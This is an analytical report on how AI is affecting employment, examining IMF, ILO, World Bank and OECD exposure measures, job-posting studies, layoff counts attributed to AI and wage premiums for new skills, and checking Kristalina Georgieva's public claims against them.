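Pizzinelli and colleagues argued that differences in equipment are unlikely to change an occupation's essential activities. They added that where equipment does change them, the occupational classification already reflects this, because it counts a factory worker with hardly any machinery as a laborer, not a machine operator. This is reasonable for factories, but the classification has no separate category for clerks without computers. Cazzaniga and colleagues were more cautious and acknowledged that tasks within an occupation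 can vary significantly between countries.

Newer research suggests that the variation is large. *Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025), a working paper from the Polish research institute IBS, adjusts the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans for the tasks workers do in each country. Differences in tasks explain about 47% of the variation in exposure between countries, and they stem mainly from how intensively people use computers and other information technology. The paper criticizes the IMF's researchers for comparing groups by occupation alone. A later version, *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages*, covers about 89% of world employment. In that version, the gap in exposure between low-income and high-income countries is about 0.8 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely exposure varies among American workers), again largely because workers in the same occupation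 do different tasks.

If this is right, both 26% and 23% overstate how exposed workers in poor countries are at present. It also partly supports Georgieva's explanation, because a lack of technology does lower exposure when the measure accounts for the tasks people do. Exposure will then rise as offices acquire computers, even if nobody changes occupation, as it already has in rich countries over the past decade. But this applies to the adjusted index, and the number she quoted comes from a method that ignores differences in tasks.

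### Other counts of exposed jobs

The ILO's 2025 index gives much lower numbers. About one in four jobs worldwide is in an occupation exposed to generative AI, allAfrica reported. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones.

The ILO scores an occupation's tasks rather than the abilities it requires. In the 2023 version of its method, as Pizzinelli and colleagues describe it, an occupation has high potential for automation if AI could do most of its tasks about equally well. If the average score is low but scores vary widely between tasks, AI is more likely to assist the worker, because it can do only some of the work. This approach still needs cut-offs, but it doesn't require half of all occupations to count as exposed. However, it ignores the responsibility and human contact that distinguish a judge from a clerk in the IMF's research.

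The IMF and the ILO define "exposed" differently, so neither total is the true one. Both find that rich countries are more exposed than poor ones, a little over twice as exposed in the IMF's 2024 figures and about three times as exposed in the ILO's. World Bank researchers reached a similar conclusion from data on 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. They expect AI to affect jobs more gradually in developing countries, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*.

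There is less agreement about who could benefit. In the IMF's figures, 27% of jobs in advanced economies combine high exposure with high complementarity, compared with 8% in low-income countries. But *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), an ILO working paper, finds that the mix of occupations in developing economies gives AI about as much potential to assist workers there as in advanced economies. Many of those workers, however, lack the digital technology they need to realize that potential.

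### Exposure and job losses

Georgieva gives three outcomes for the 40% but leaves out a fourth, that an exposed job stays as it is. A firm may find the software too expensive or unreliable, or never try it. The note does not include the speed of adoption in its exposure figures and calls it difficult to foresee.

AI could also affect jobs outside the 40%. If software lets a manager supervise more people, the firm may hire more workers, even for manual work that AI can't do. A call center in a country that uses little AI could lose its contracts to automated services abroad. New technologies also create tasks that no existing occupation includes. The exposure figures omit these effects, so 40% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of jobs AI will change.

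High complementarity doesn't guarantee anyone a job either. Cazzaniga and colleagues point out that workers who can't use AI may lose work to those who can, and that demand for some occupations may fall because AI makes workers more productive. If each judge on a court decides twice as many cases and the total number of cases stays the same, the court needs half as many judges.

Past employment figures only weakly support treating exposure as a warning of job losses. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an OECD study from before ChatGPT, extended the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans to 23 countries and found no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure and its employment growth. Among occupations with heavy computer use, employment grew faster in the more exposed ones. The IMF's newer research suggests that complementarity matters more. Jaumotte and colleagues found lower employment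 in American occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, such as clerical work, in regions where employers were asking for more AI skills.

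## What has happened to hiring in exposed occupations

Exposure scores identify where AI could change work, but not whether employers have acted. IMF researchers examined job postings for evidence of this in two studies published in 2026. A chapter of the IMF's October *Regional Economic Outlook* for Asia and the Pacific uses about 40 million online postings from 19 economies, tracked monthly to April 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026). *How Is Labor Demand Changing as AI Improves? New Global Evidence*, a working paper, covers more than 700 million postings from 110 economies, as SunStar reported in *IMF: AI shifts jobs, raises demand for new skills*.

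Both studies found that job advertisements for highly exposed occupations have fallen by nearly 10% relative to those for other occupations. The studies share a design and probably some of their data, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. Neither study counts people who have lost their jobs.

### Comparing occupations within an industry

The researchers compared more exposed occupations with less exposed ones in the same economy, industry and month, because any drop in advertisements for programmers after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 could have had other causes. The hiring boom that followed the pandemic was ending, and borrowing had become expensive. The Indian Express gives coding as an example of a highly exposed job and managing relationships with suppliers as a less exposed one. According to Lee (2026), in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, the IMF sorted the occupations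 using the exposure index that Pizzinelli and colleagues had adapted.

The IMF measures the kind of relative fall in job postings that doesn't show whether the total number of vacancies went up or down. Suppose the banks in one country used to advertise 1,000 coding jobs and 500 supplier-management jobs a month, and two years later they advertise 720 and 400. Supplier-management postings have fallen by 20%. If coding postings had also fallen by 20%, there would be 800, so the relative fall in coding postings is 10%. Now suppose the banks instead advertise 1,080 coding jobs and 600 supplier-management jobs. They are advertising more coding jobs than before, but the relative fall is again 10%, because there would be 1,200 coding postings if they had grown as fast as supplier-management postings.

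The comparison removes the effects of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a national recession or a bad year for banking. The researchers also adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, since the pandemic changed demand for remote work. Postings for the two groups moved almost in step before ChatGPT, which makes it more plausible that they would have kept doing so without it.

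The comparison can't correct for a cause that affected exposed occupations more than others in the same industry. A bank facing high interest rates may cancel a software project and the coding vacancies that came with it, but it still needs people to manage its suppliers. Lee similarly objects that high interest rates and slow growth coincided with the fall in 2024 and 2025, so AI may not explain all of it. The comparison also corrects for overhiring after the pandemic if banks hired too many people of every kind, but not if they hired too many programmers in particular.

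The timing fits an effect of AI reasonably well. In Asia, the gap between the two groups barely changed until mid-2023 and then widened measurably in 2024 and 2025, as one would expect if firms needed time to try the technology. But expensive borrowing also takes time to affect hiring, so the delay doesn't show that AI was the cause.

### The size of the fall

Worldwide, the relative fall grew gradually, averaging about 6% over the whole period but reaching close to 10% toward the end. The later figure is the better guide to recent hiring. Georgieva used the end-of-period figure for Asia in her October article.

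The working paper also tested the IMF's second score, complementarity. Among highly exposed occupations, postings fell by about 9.5% where complementarity was low and 4.7% where it was high. These are probably averages over the whole period, since the overall average of 6% lies between them. If so, the recent falls would be larger.

The complementarity score had been based largely on the researchers' judgment about which work people would still want a person to do. The new result suggests that the score helps predict what employers do. But demand for the workers whom complementarity was supposed to protect also fell relative to less exposed occupations. Their work may have become more productive, but so far this has not led employers to advertise for more of them.

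Neither group's pay has clearly risen or fallen so far. Divya Kirti, a senior economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, presented the research in Bangkok on 12 October, the day of Georgieva's panel. He said the researchers had looked for an effect on wages but found no clear evidence of one, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI衝擊亞洲就業市場 IMF：相關職缺需求降1成*.

The fall was largest in advanced economies, smaller in emerging markets, and too small to distinguish from chance in low-income countries. The method compares exposed and less exposed occupations within each country, so having fewer exposed jobs doesn't by itself explain the smaller fall in poorer countries. Employers in low-income countries seem to treat the two groups much as they did before. The slow adoption Georgieva describes is a plausible explanation for this, though it doesn't explain the IMF's exposure figures.

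The data may also be too incomplete to show an effect. Lee points out that online postings miss informal work, many small businesses and jobs people find through acquaintances, all of which are common in poor countries. Even if the effect is close to zero today, it may not stay that way. According to Lee, the IMF warns that in India, Indonesia and the Philippines, the jobs these economies need to create are more exposed to AI than the jobs people have now.

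World Bank researchers found a larger fall in South Asia, but for a narrower group. Using 28 million postings from 2020 to 2025, they estimated that generative AI had reduced monthly listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations with the highest exposure and lowest complementarity (Rajora, 2025, *GenAI led to 20% fall in white-collar job listings in S Asia*). Call center agents and software developers were among those affected. Only about 7% of South Asian jobs are both highly exposed and low in complementarity, so even a steep fall in this group would have little effect on total employment.

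### Why the fall stopped deepening

The IMF also compared the fall in postings with the progress of AI, as measured by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR rates a system by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them.

When ChatGPT appeared, AI could do tasks that take a person seconds, such as simple arithmetic, and hiring hardly changed. By the time it could find and fix errors in a small code library, which takes a person about an hour, demand in exposed occupations had dropped by nearly 10%. AI can now do tasks that take a person a day, such as training a machine learning model, but the gap has not widened. The global study found that the fall leveled off at about the same point.

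This is surprising because, if employers stopped hiring for work as soon as AI could do it, vacancies should have fallen much more as AI went from one-hour tasks to day-long ones. The IMF's main explanation is that employers still need people for knowledge work but increasingly want those who can use AI. The resulting new openings offset some of the lost ones, but not enough to return demand to its old path.

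According to the IMF, about 6% of firms in Asia ask for AI skills in their job postings, and these firms' demand for workers is growing faster than other firms', even in exposed occupations. The global study of more than 560,000 firms found a similar pattern. This evidence suggests that firms that adopt AI will not necessarily need fewer people.

But this doesn't show that adopting AI causes firms to hire. A company with rising sales can more easily afford both new technology and new staff. A firm that publishes 500 advertisements is also statistically more likely to mention AI in at least one of them than a firm that publishes five. And if adopters are expanding, much of the weakness in exposed occupations probably comes from firms that don't advertise for AI skills. Some of these firms may be using AI without mentioning it in postings, or losing business to competitors that use it, but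 others may be cutting back for reasons unrelated to AI.

A less comforting explanation is that most firms are far behind the technology. An AI system that can do a day's work makes no difference to a company that hasn't given it access to the necessary records or decided who will check the results. The IMF sees the small number of adopters as a sign of barriers to fitting AI into existing work. If those barriers stopped the fall, it could resume when firms overcome them.

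The one-hour point may not be a true threshold either. AI improved throughout the period, so any change in hiring once it could do one-hour tasks may instead reflect changes in interest rates, sales or employers' expectations around the same time. The Asian data also stop in April 2026, so they don't cover employers' responses to more recent systems.

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025) compared job postings for the half of US occupations that AI could more easily replace with postings for the other half. After ChatGPT's launch, postings for the more replaceable half fell by an average of 12% relative to the rest. The estimated effect grew from 6% in the first year to 18% by the third.

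Part of the difference may come from the choice of occupations, since their score measures the risk of replacement, not just exposure. Their 12% is closer to the IMF's 9.5% for exposed occupations with low complementarity than to its average of 6%. They also had less time to observe a plateau, since their study was published in 2025. Both results could be right if the American decline leveled off later, but the IMF's finding is too recent, and too dependent on how researchers group occupations, to treat as settled.

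*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (November 2026) scores firms by their exposure to AI in general and to AI agents in particular, then tracks their job postings. Firms whose exposure to agents was one standard deviation higher had about 3% lower growth in postings over the next six months and about 4% lower over nine. For exposure to AI in general, the figures were about 1% and 2%. Agents may therefore be adding to the slowdown that earlier AI began. But the paper compares firms, and if customers move from one firm to another, vacancies can fall at the first and rise at the second without changing the total.

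### From vacancies to employment

A fall in hiring takes years to have its full effect on employment. Imagine an occupation of 1,000 people in which a fifth leave every year, to retire or do something else. Employers normally hire 200 replacements, so employment is steady. Now they cut hiring by 10%, to 180, and keep it there.

In the first year 200 people leave and 180 arrive, so 980 remain. In the second year a fifth of those 980, or 196, leave and another 180 arrive, so 964 remain. Employment falls more slowly each year because a fifth of a smaller workforce is fewer people. It settles at 900, when employers hire 180 people a year and the same number leave.

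The change is even slower in an occupation that people rarely leave. If only 5% of 1,000 workers leave each year, employers normally hire 50 replacements, and a 10% cut in hiring reduces this to 45.

| People employed | If 20% leave each year | If 5% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After 1 year | 980 | 995 |
| After 2 years | 964 | 990 |
| After 5 years | 933 | 977 |
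| After 10 years | 911 | 960 |
| In the long run | 900 | 900 |

Lee reports from the IMF's Asian chapter that about 5% of workers change occupation in a year. Retirement and other departures would add to that turnover, so many real occupations probably lie between the two columns. The IMF also found no sign of workers moving toward less exposed occupations.

The example also shows why a plateau in postings is not a recovery. Hiring drops once, by 20 people a year, and then gets no worse. But employment keeps shrinking every year, and even with high turnover, barely a third of the eventual fall has happened after two years. The IMF likewise says that the effect of the shortfall will build up gradually.

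In reality, the link between postings and employment is looser, because one advertisement may fill several positions or none, and firms also promote from within. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), another study of postings, cautions that postings record what employers ask for when hiring and don't directly measure the work inside firms or the experience of people who already have jobs. If demand for an occupation is growing for other reasons, the same 10% shortfall may appear only as slower growth.

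Nobody in the example loses a job, but 20 fewer people enter the occupation each year, and many of those who miss out are young.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Layoffs are easier to see and attract more attention. The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts US-based employers announce and records the reasons they give, with AI as a separate category since 2023. It attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in 2025, according to Financial Express (2026), and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

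Challenger's monthly figures have varied greatly. The table takes May's figure from Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026), September's from IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), October's from Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) and November's from aktiencheck.de's *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026).

| 2026 | All announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
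|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Swings in the number of job cuts attributed to AI, including the 97% drop between May and October, reflect which large companies happened to announce cuts and how they explained them, not changes in AI's ability to replace workers. By October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the main reason for cuts in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026).

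Until November, the companies that blamed AI for job cuts were mostly in technology, but that month insurers and makers of consumer products did so too, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026). In Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, named Procter & Gamble and Allstate as companies that had at least alluded to AI when announcing sizable cuts. This could mean that AI is beginning to affect businesses outside technology, though one month is little evidence.

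Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, keeps a separate count. It found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Challenger's total from 2023 to October 2026 was similar, at 193,226. The two counts overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them would count many cuts twice.

Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compared Goldman's count of announced layoffs with its estimate that building data centers has created 319,000 construction jobs. The construction figure is more than 100,000 higher, but the difference doesn't measure the net number of jobs AI has created, because the construction figure estimates how far employment has risen above its usual trend since 2022, while the layoff figure is a tally of announcements.

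### What the layoff counts leave out and let in

Companies have reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". A chief executive who says software can now do the work sounds more forward-looking than one who admits that sales are weak or that the company hired too many people. Financial Express describes companies that attribute cuts to AI they plan to adopt, even when the technology can't yet do the work.

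People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have announced layoffs while committing large sums to AI infrastructure. If a company dismisses staff to help pay for a data center, AI is a reason for the layoffs, but they don't show that it can replace the people who left.

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI may also be too low. They leave out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never open and teams that shrink as people leave, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026). In the example of the 1,000 workers, the count would be zero even though the occupation eventually loses 100 positions. If the IMF's research is right that employers have mainly reduced hiring, layoff counts miss most of the effect.

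A survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, avoids some of these problems by asking employers directly. The survey, published on 1 December, covers more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, including the United States. Of the employers that use AI, 11% had reduced their staff in the past year and 39% had increased it. A similar share of employers that don't use AI, 12%, had reduced their staff. The OECD concluded that AI had not been a major cause of job losses.

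Of the 11% of AI-using employers that had reduced staff, 9% said AI played an important part and another 24% called it a minor factor. AI was therefore an important reason for staff cuts at only about 1% of the employers that use it. The share of jobs affected may differ, because a single large employer can cut more positions than hundreds of small ones. Healthier firms may also be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of its effect in the survey's comparison of users with non-users.

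Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, goes further than the OECD, saying he sees "zero evidence of job losses because of AI" in payroll data. This is easy to defend for the national total, because Goldman's count of about 5,000 layoffs a month is far too small to stand out and many people who lose one job soon find another.

"Zero evidence" is harder to defend in particular industries. Goldman found that employment in American call centers is 39% below its earlier trend, Infobae reported. The movement of call centers abroad and other causes may have contributed, but AI is now good at much of the work they do. Goldman's estimate across occupations is much smaller. In the United States, Canada and France, annual employment growth has been about 0.1 percentage points lower for an occupation in which AI could do 10% more of the work.

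### Georgieva's two statements

On 12 October, Georgieva said that routine jobs were already shrinking, but in an article three days later she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market". The studies of postings at first make these statements seem harder to reconcile, but in the same article she cited the 10% fall in Asian employers' demand for highly exposed occupations.

The article's wording supports the generous reading that she meant total employment. Just before the disputed phrase, she wrote that it was too early to predict "the toll on employment". Employers can advertise 10% fewer jobs in some occupations for a year or two before total employment changes noticeably, as the example of the 1,000 workers shows. If employers are hiring more in less exposed occupations, the total may not fall at all.

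American data largely support this reading. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. In one week at the end of the month, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday probably reduced the number somewhat. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, a poor result but a tiny change.

An effect as small as Goldman's estimate would be hard to see in these figures. Goldman used a model to estimate that in June, AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. In December, government statisticians lowered their figures for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, an average of 39,000 a month, which is more than three times the effect Goldman estimated.

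Low unemployment doesn't rule out harm, however. Claims for unemployment benefits mostly come from people who have just lost a job, so they are a poor measure of how hard it is to get a first one. The Business Times described the American labor market in early November as having few layoffs but limited opportunities for job seekers. Reduced hiring because of AI would produce that combination, but so would employers' worries about high costs and an uncertain economy.

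Taken literally, Georgieva's statement of 15 October is wrong, because hiring is part of the job market and the IMF's own researchers had found a change in it. Goldman's economists were more precise in August, when they wrote that AI's drag on hiring was "clearly visible" in employment data but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, Goldman had reported in another memo that the effect had spread beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

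A recession could change the overall figures quickly. In one of three scenarios in the IMF's Asian chapter, AI's effects on work emerge all at once in the next downturn. Goldman's economists gave a similar warning on 22 October, noting that in the past, technology tended to displace more people when the economy was weak. They expect AI to displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, though not all of them would stay unemployed. A firm that let its staff shrink slowly while business was good may decide, when orders fall, that it can do without the rest of the team. Anyone measuring AI's effect then would have to separate it from the recession's.

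## Which jobs are growing: new skills and low-paid services

In Bangkok, Georgieva cited the IMF's findings on the United States, including that 10% of jobs call for AI skills and that low-paid work is growing, to reject the idea that AI is destroying work. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*, quotes her: "Burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people." She added that this might change.

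### Finding the study

News reports of the panel don't name the study. The closest match is *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a January 2026 staff note by Jaumotte and colleagues. Georgieva (2026) presented its results that month in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* and has repeated them several times since. At Davos she said that one in ten jobs was "already enhanced" and that the people in them spend more locally, according to Fortune (2026). In February she said the total effect on employment was positive "in areas we study", Business Today (2026) reported. That wording fits the note, which compares local areas of the United States.

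In Bangkok, Georgieva also mentioned growth in construction and data centers, but the note has no finding about either. She may have added her own observation or drawn on newer research, but the IMF doesn't appear to have published a later American study with the same results.

The note uses online job postings from six countries, collected by a company called Lightcast. The American postings go back to 2010, so the researchers could see which skills employers had only recently begun to request. Of more than 30,000 skills, they call a skill new if less than 1% of the American postings that list it between 2010 and 2024 date from 2010 or 2011. A skill that appears in 50,000 postings over the whole period is therefore new if fewer than 500 of them come from the first two years. (The researchers also correct for the number of postings in each year.)

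By this test, Tableau, a program for exploring data, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, both count as new skills. Skills keep this label permanently, so a tool that was rare in 2011 and common by 2018 still counts as new in 2024.

### What the 10% counts

About one in ten job postings in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, compared with about one in twenty in emerging markets. Information technology accounts for more than half of these skills, but many have little to do with AI, such as telecare for nurses or running a company's social media accounts. AI skills appeared in fewer than 1% of American postings before 2015 and in almost 5% by the first half of 2025.

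According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, Georgieva said that 10% of American jobs already require AI skills. That is about twice what the note supports, even if job postings are a fair sample of jobs. They are not quite a fair sample, because employers advertise professional jobs online more than other jobs. A company that finds its warehouse workers by word of mouth may post only its vacancies for analysts, so all of its postings could list data skills that few of its employees need. Postings could also understate the share of jobs that require AI skills, because a firm that trains its own staff to use AI may never advertise for the skill.

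Two accounts of Georgieva's panel on 16 October give other descriptions of the 10%. The Associated Press report describes them as jobs that AI might transform or create. *Tackling AI's Labor Paradox* (Daly, 2026) describes them as higher-paying skilled jobs that didn't exist before. The note doesn't support Daly's description, because existing occupations can require new skills, as when employers ask accountants to know Tableau.

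Jaumotte and colleagues looked separately at new kinds of job, which they identified by title. Of the American postings with an emerging job title, 16.8% list a new skill, compared with 8.8% of those with an existing title. Employers pay more for new skills whether or not the job is new, but they don't pay more for an emerging title itself.

Georgieva correctly wrote in her January article that one in ten job postings require at least one new skill. Later versions of the claim replaced "postings" with "jobs" and "new skills" with "AI skills."

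### What new skills pay

To estimate the value of a new skill, Jaumotte and colleagues compared job postings from 2020 to 2024, matched by detailed occupation, industry, county, year and number of listed skills. Postings that asked for a new skill offered about 3% to 3.4% higher pay in the United States and Britain, and the premium was larger for some postings.

| What the posting asks for | Extra pay, United States | Extra pay, United Kingdom |
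|---|---|---|
| Four or more new skills | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| A new skill in building AI | More than 8% | About 7.5–8% |
| A new skill in using AI | About 2% | About 7.5–8% |

For an American job that pays $60,000, the ability to use AI tools adds about $1,200 a year, and the ability to build them adds at least $4,800. New skills unrelated to AI add about 2.5%, slightly more than the ability to use AI. Employers ask more often for the AI skill that pays less. In 2024, about half of the American postings that mentioned AI asked only for skills in using it, a quarter only for skills in building it, and a quarter for both.

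These figures don't show how much a worker would gain by learning the skill. An employer who asks for experience with AI may also want other abilities that the posting doesn't list, and offer more pay for those. Americans whose online profiles list new skills are also more likely to have at least a bachelor's degree (85%, compared with 60% of those who list only older skills).

### From higher pay to restaurant jobs

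Georgieva attributes the growth in low-paid work to spending by these better-paid workers. "When they're paid better, they spend more money in the local economy," she said at Davos. Restaurants and hotels then need more staff.

Jaumotte and colleagues tested whether new skills affect local employment by comparing American commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, between 2013 and 2023. They predicted each zone's demand for new skills from the occupations it had in 2000 and from early demand for such skills in California and Britain. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because employers in a city that is booming for other reasons may also seek more new skills.

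Average wages rose by 2.3% and employment by 1.3% for each extra percentage point of postings that asked for new skills. The share of such postings grew by 3.3 points over the decade, which implies gains of about 7.6% in wages and 4.3% in employment. High-skill occupations, such as managers and engineers, gained most. Low-skill occupations also gained, which the researchers attribute to spending on services. They found no statistically significant effect on other white-collar and blue-collar occupations. This finding is weaker than Georgieva's claim that routine jobs are shrinking, since it shows only that those jobs did not share in the growth.

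Extra pay alone probably can't explain much of the increase in service jobs. Suppose 1,000 workers earning $60,000 a year each get a 3% raise, or $1,800, and spend half of it in local restaurants. The restaurants take in an extra $900,000 a year. If a third of that goes to wages, the $300,000 pays for ten jobs at $30,000, or one for every hundred people who got a raise.

New residents have a larger effect. If 100 well-paid workers move to the town and each spends $18,000 a year on local services, businesses take in $1.8 million. If the same share goes to wages, they can hire 20 people. But the towns those workers left lose the same spending.

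The note estimates that new skills raised local population by 5.3%, more than the 4.3% increase in employment, so some of the job growth probably came from people moving between regions. Comparing regions can show that places with more demand for new skills did better than others, but not that the country as a whole gained jobs.

Low-paid services could also grow for a less welcome reason, the Baumol effect. As Jaumotte and colleagues describe it, automation lets an industry produce more with fewer people, and the displaced workers move to industries where productivity grows slowly, such as restaurants. Georgieva's remark about young people serving coffee because they can't get office jobs fits this explanation better than her account of local spending.

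Pay should rise if customers' spending is creating restaurant jobs, because restaurants have to compete for staff, but fall or stagnate if displaced workers are competing for those jobs. The note's summary, which covers both wages and employment, lists low-skill workers among the main beneficiaries of new skills. This supports the spending explanation for the decade the note studied.

### AI skills on their own

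The local gains come from all new skills together. When the researchers looked only at AI skills, they found no gain in total employment.

They also found lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, where AI is more likely to replace workers. These occupations make up about 30% of employment. For each extra percentage point of a region's job postings that asked for AI skills, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower after five years than in other regions. Demand for AI skills rose by 0.57 points, which implies a shortfall of about 3.6% (6.3 × 0.57). This compares regions, so it doesn't mean that employment in these occupations fell by 3.6%.

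The researchers found no significant effect for occupations with high exposure and high complementarity. In low-exposure occupations, employment was about 4% to 5% lower one year and three years after AI skills arrived, with no significant difference at other times. This doesn't fit Georgieva's explanation well, because low-exposure occupations include much manual and service work, which should have grown if the spending of well-paid AI workers was creating jobs. The researchers suggest that losses in other occupations may have spilled over. In that case, lower spending would be reducing service employment, as when a clerk who has lost a job eats out less.

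In Bangkok, Georgieva presented demand for AI skills and a positive net effect on employment as a single finding. In the note, the positive effect is associated with new skills in general, many of which are unrelated to AI.

The results for AI skills are also too old to show how generative AI will affect jobs. The note came out in January 2026, so its five-year estimate can only come from places where AI skills appeared by about 2020, well before ChatGPT. Today's tools could create more service jobs than earlier ones did, or replace more office workers.

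The job gains may not extend to other countries either. In 96 German local labor markets between 2019 and 2023, each extra point of demand for new skills raised average wages by 0.9%, but the researchers found no significant effect on employment. Employment fell where few workers had union representation. Jaumotte and colleagues note that four years is a short period and that German labor rules slow adjustment.

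### Jobs building data centers

News reports differ on which low-paid jobs Georgieva said were growing. Reuters named construction and data centers, while Thai PBS Policy Watch's *เตือนสึนามิ AI เปลี่ยนโลก กระทบตำแหน่งงาน 40% ทั่วโลก* (2026) named construction and services. Fore mentioned restaurants and data-center construction. 24 Chasa listed construction, data centers and services, so she probably named all three and the other reports shortened the list.

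Service businesses such as restaurants hire when local people have more to spend, while construction jobs at data centers depend on the investment boom and could exist even if AI had raised nobody's pay. The January note doesn't show growth in construction. It found no significant effect for blue-collar work, which normally includes the building trades, and its main comparison ended in 2023, before much of the boom.

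Goldman Sachs's December estimate of 319,000 data-center construction jobs above trend is better evidence. That is a large number for one kind of building, but only about 0.2% of American jobs.

How long these jobs last depends on whether companies keep building. Suppose a data center takes 1,000 builders two years to finish and then needs 50 technicians to run it. If companies start another nearby every two years, the builders stay employed, and after ten years there are also 250 technicians. If construction then stops, the 1,000 building jobs end and only the 250 technician jobs remain.

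Builders can therefore keep their jobs even if AI investment levels off and stops adding to economic growth, but many would lose them in the slump that the IMF modeled.

Construction isn't always low-paid, either. Fore includes data-center construction among the lower-paying roles but links to an earlier Fortune story about six-figure careers for plumbers and electricians. Electricians can also work on houses or factories after a data center is finished, so their skills may still be useful after the boom.

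### Emerging AI skills and the firms that want them

The IMF's later working paper on job postings in 110 economies uses a narrower list of skills than the January note. It covers 51 emerging AI skills, which employers almost never advertised for before 2023. According to SunStar, these include prompt engineering (writing effective instructions for AI), building AI agents, and using products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The list also includes more technical skills such as retrieval-augmented generation, which lets an AI system look up documents before it answers.

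Demand for these skills has grown fastest in occupations that were already highly exposed to AI. Postings for these occupations have fallen relative to others, and employers are asking more of the people they do hire.

yam News' *IMF談亞洲徵才* (2026) reports that Kirti, the IMF economist who presented the Asian research, described three kinds of AI skills at an event in Bangkok. Workers may need to understand AI well enough to use it in everyday work, to write prompts and run agents, or to connect AI with a company's own data and knowledge. An accounts clerk might learn the first fairly quickly, but connecting an AI system to a company's payment records requires someone who understands both the system and the records.

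About 6% of Asian firms ask for AI skills, and they have increased their job postings faster than other firms, but this may be because growing firms can more easily afford AI. The January note gives some support for this explanation. Among large American companies, those that ask for new skills tend to be younger, more innovative, more productive and less short of money, all of which could help them grow without AI.

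Even if AI helps a firm grow, other firms may shrink. For example, two insurers might each have 100 employees. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins customers from the other, growing to 110 employees while its rival shrinks to 85. Anyone comparing the two would correctly find that the adopter hired more, but their total employment has fallen from 200 to 195.

Research from France found that firms that adopt AI are more likely to expand hiring across several types of workers, but Jaumotte and colleagues point out that it doesn't count jobs lost at competitors. Their own comparison of American regions includes those losses, at least when the competitors are in the same region, and it found no overall gain from AI skills.

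Job postings also don't capture every way firms acquire skills. Some firms buy a smaller company to get its staff, and the note finds that they then advertise less for new skills. A firm can therefore be investing heavily in AI even when its postings for new skills fall.

Some of the new skills may not stay valuable for long. According to Daly, Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said on the 16 October panel that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could automate the jobs it creates. Prompt engineering is an obvious candidate, because employers will have less reason to pay extra for it if AI systems get better at understanding ordinary requests.

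### More jobs, lower average pay

An economy can gain jobs while average pay falls. If 100 jobs each pay $60,000, five of them disappear, and employers create two jobs at $80,000 and five at $30,000, the number of jobs rises to 102 but average pay falls to about $58,900.

| | Number of jobs | Pay per job | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original jobs that remain | 95 | $60,000 | $5,700,000 |
| New skilled jobs | 2 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
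| New service jobs | 5 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| All jobs | 102 | $58,900 (average) | $6,010,000 |

There are two more jobs than before and total pay has risen by $10,000, but average pay has fallen by almost 2%. Nobody who kept a job took a pay cut. The median, the pay of the person in the middle, is still $60,000, so a government that tracked only employment and median pay would see no problem. Of the five people who lost their jobs, at most two can move into the better-paid jobs. The other three would have to accept half their former pay or stay out of work.

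A small raise for the remaining workers would hide the loss. If AI made those 95 workers productive enough to earn 2% more, average pay would be slightly more than $60,000, even though the five displaced workers would be no better off.

The United States may be closer to this second case. In the January note, average wages rose in regions with more demand for new skills, even as employment growth was stronger at the top and bottom of the labor market. The note supports Georgieva's concern about the mix of jobs, but it doesn't show that average pay is falling.

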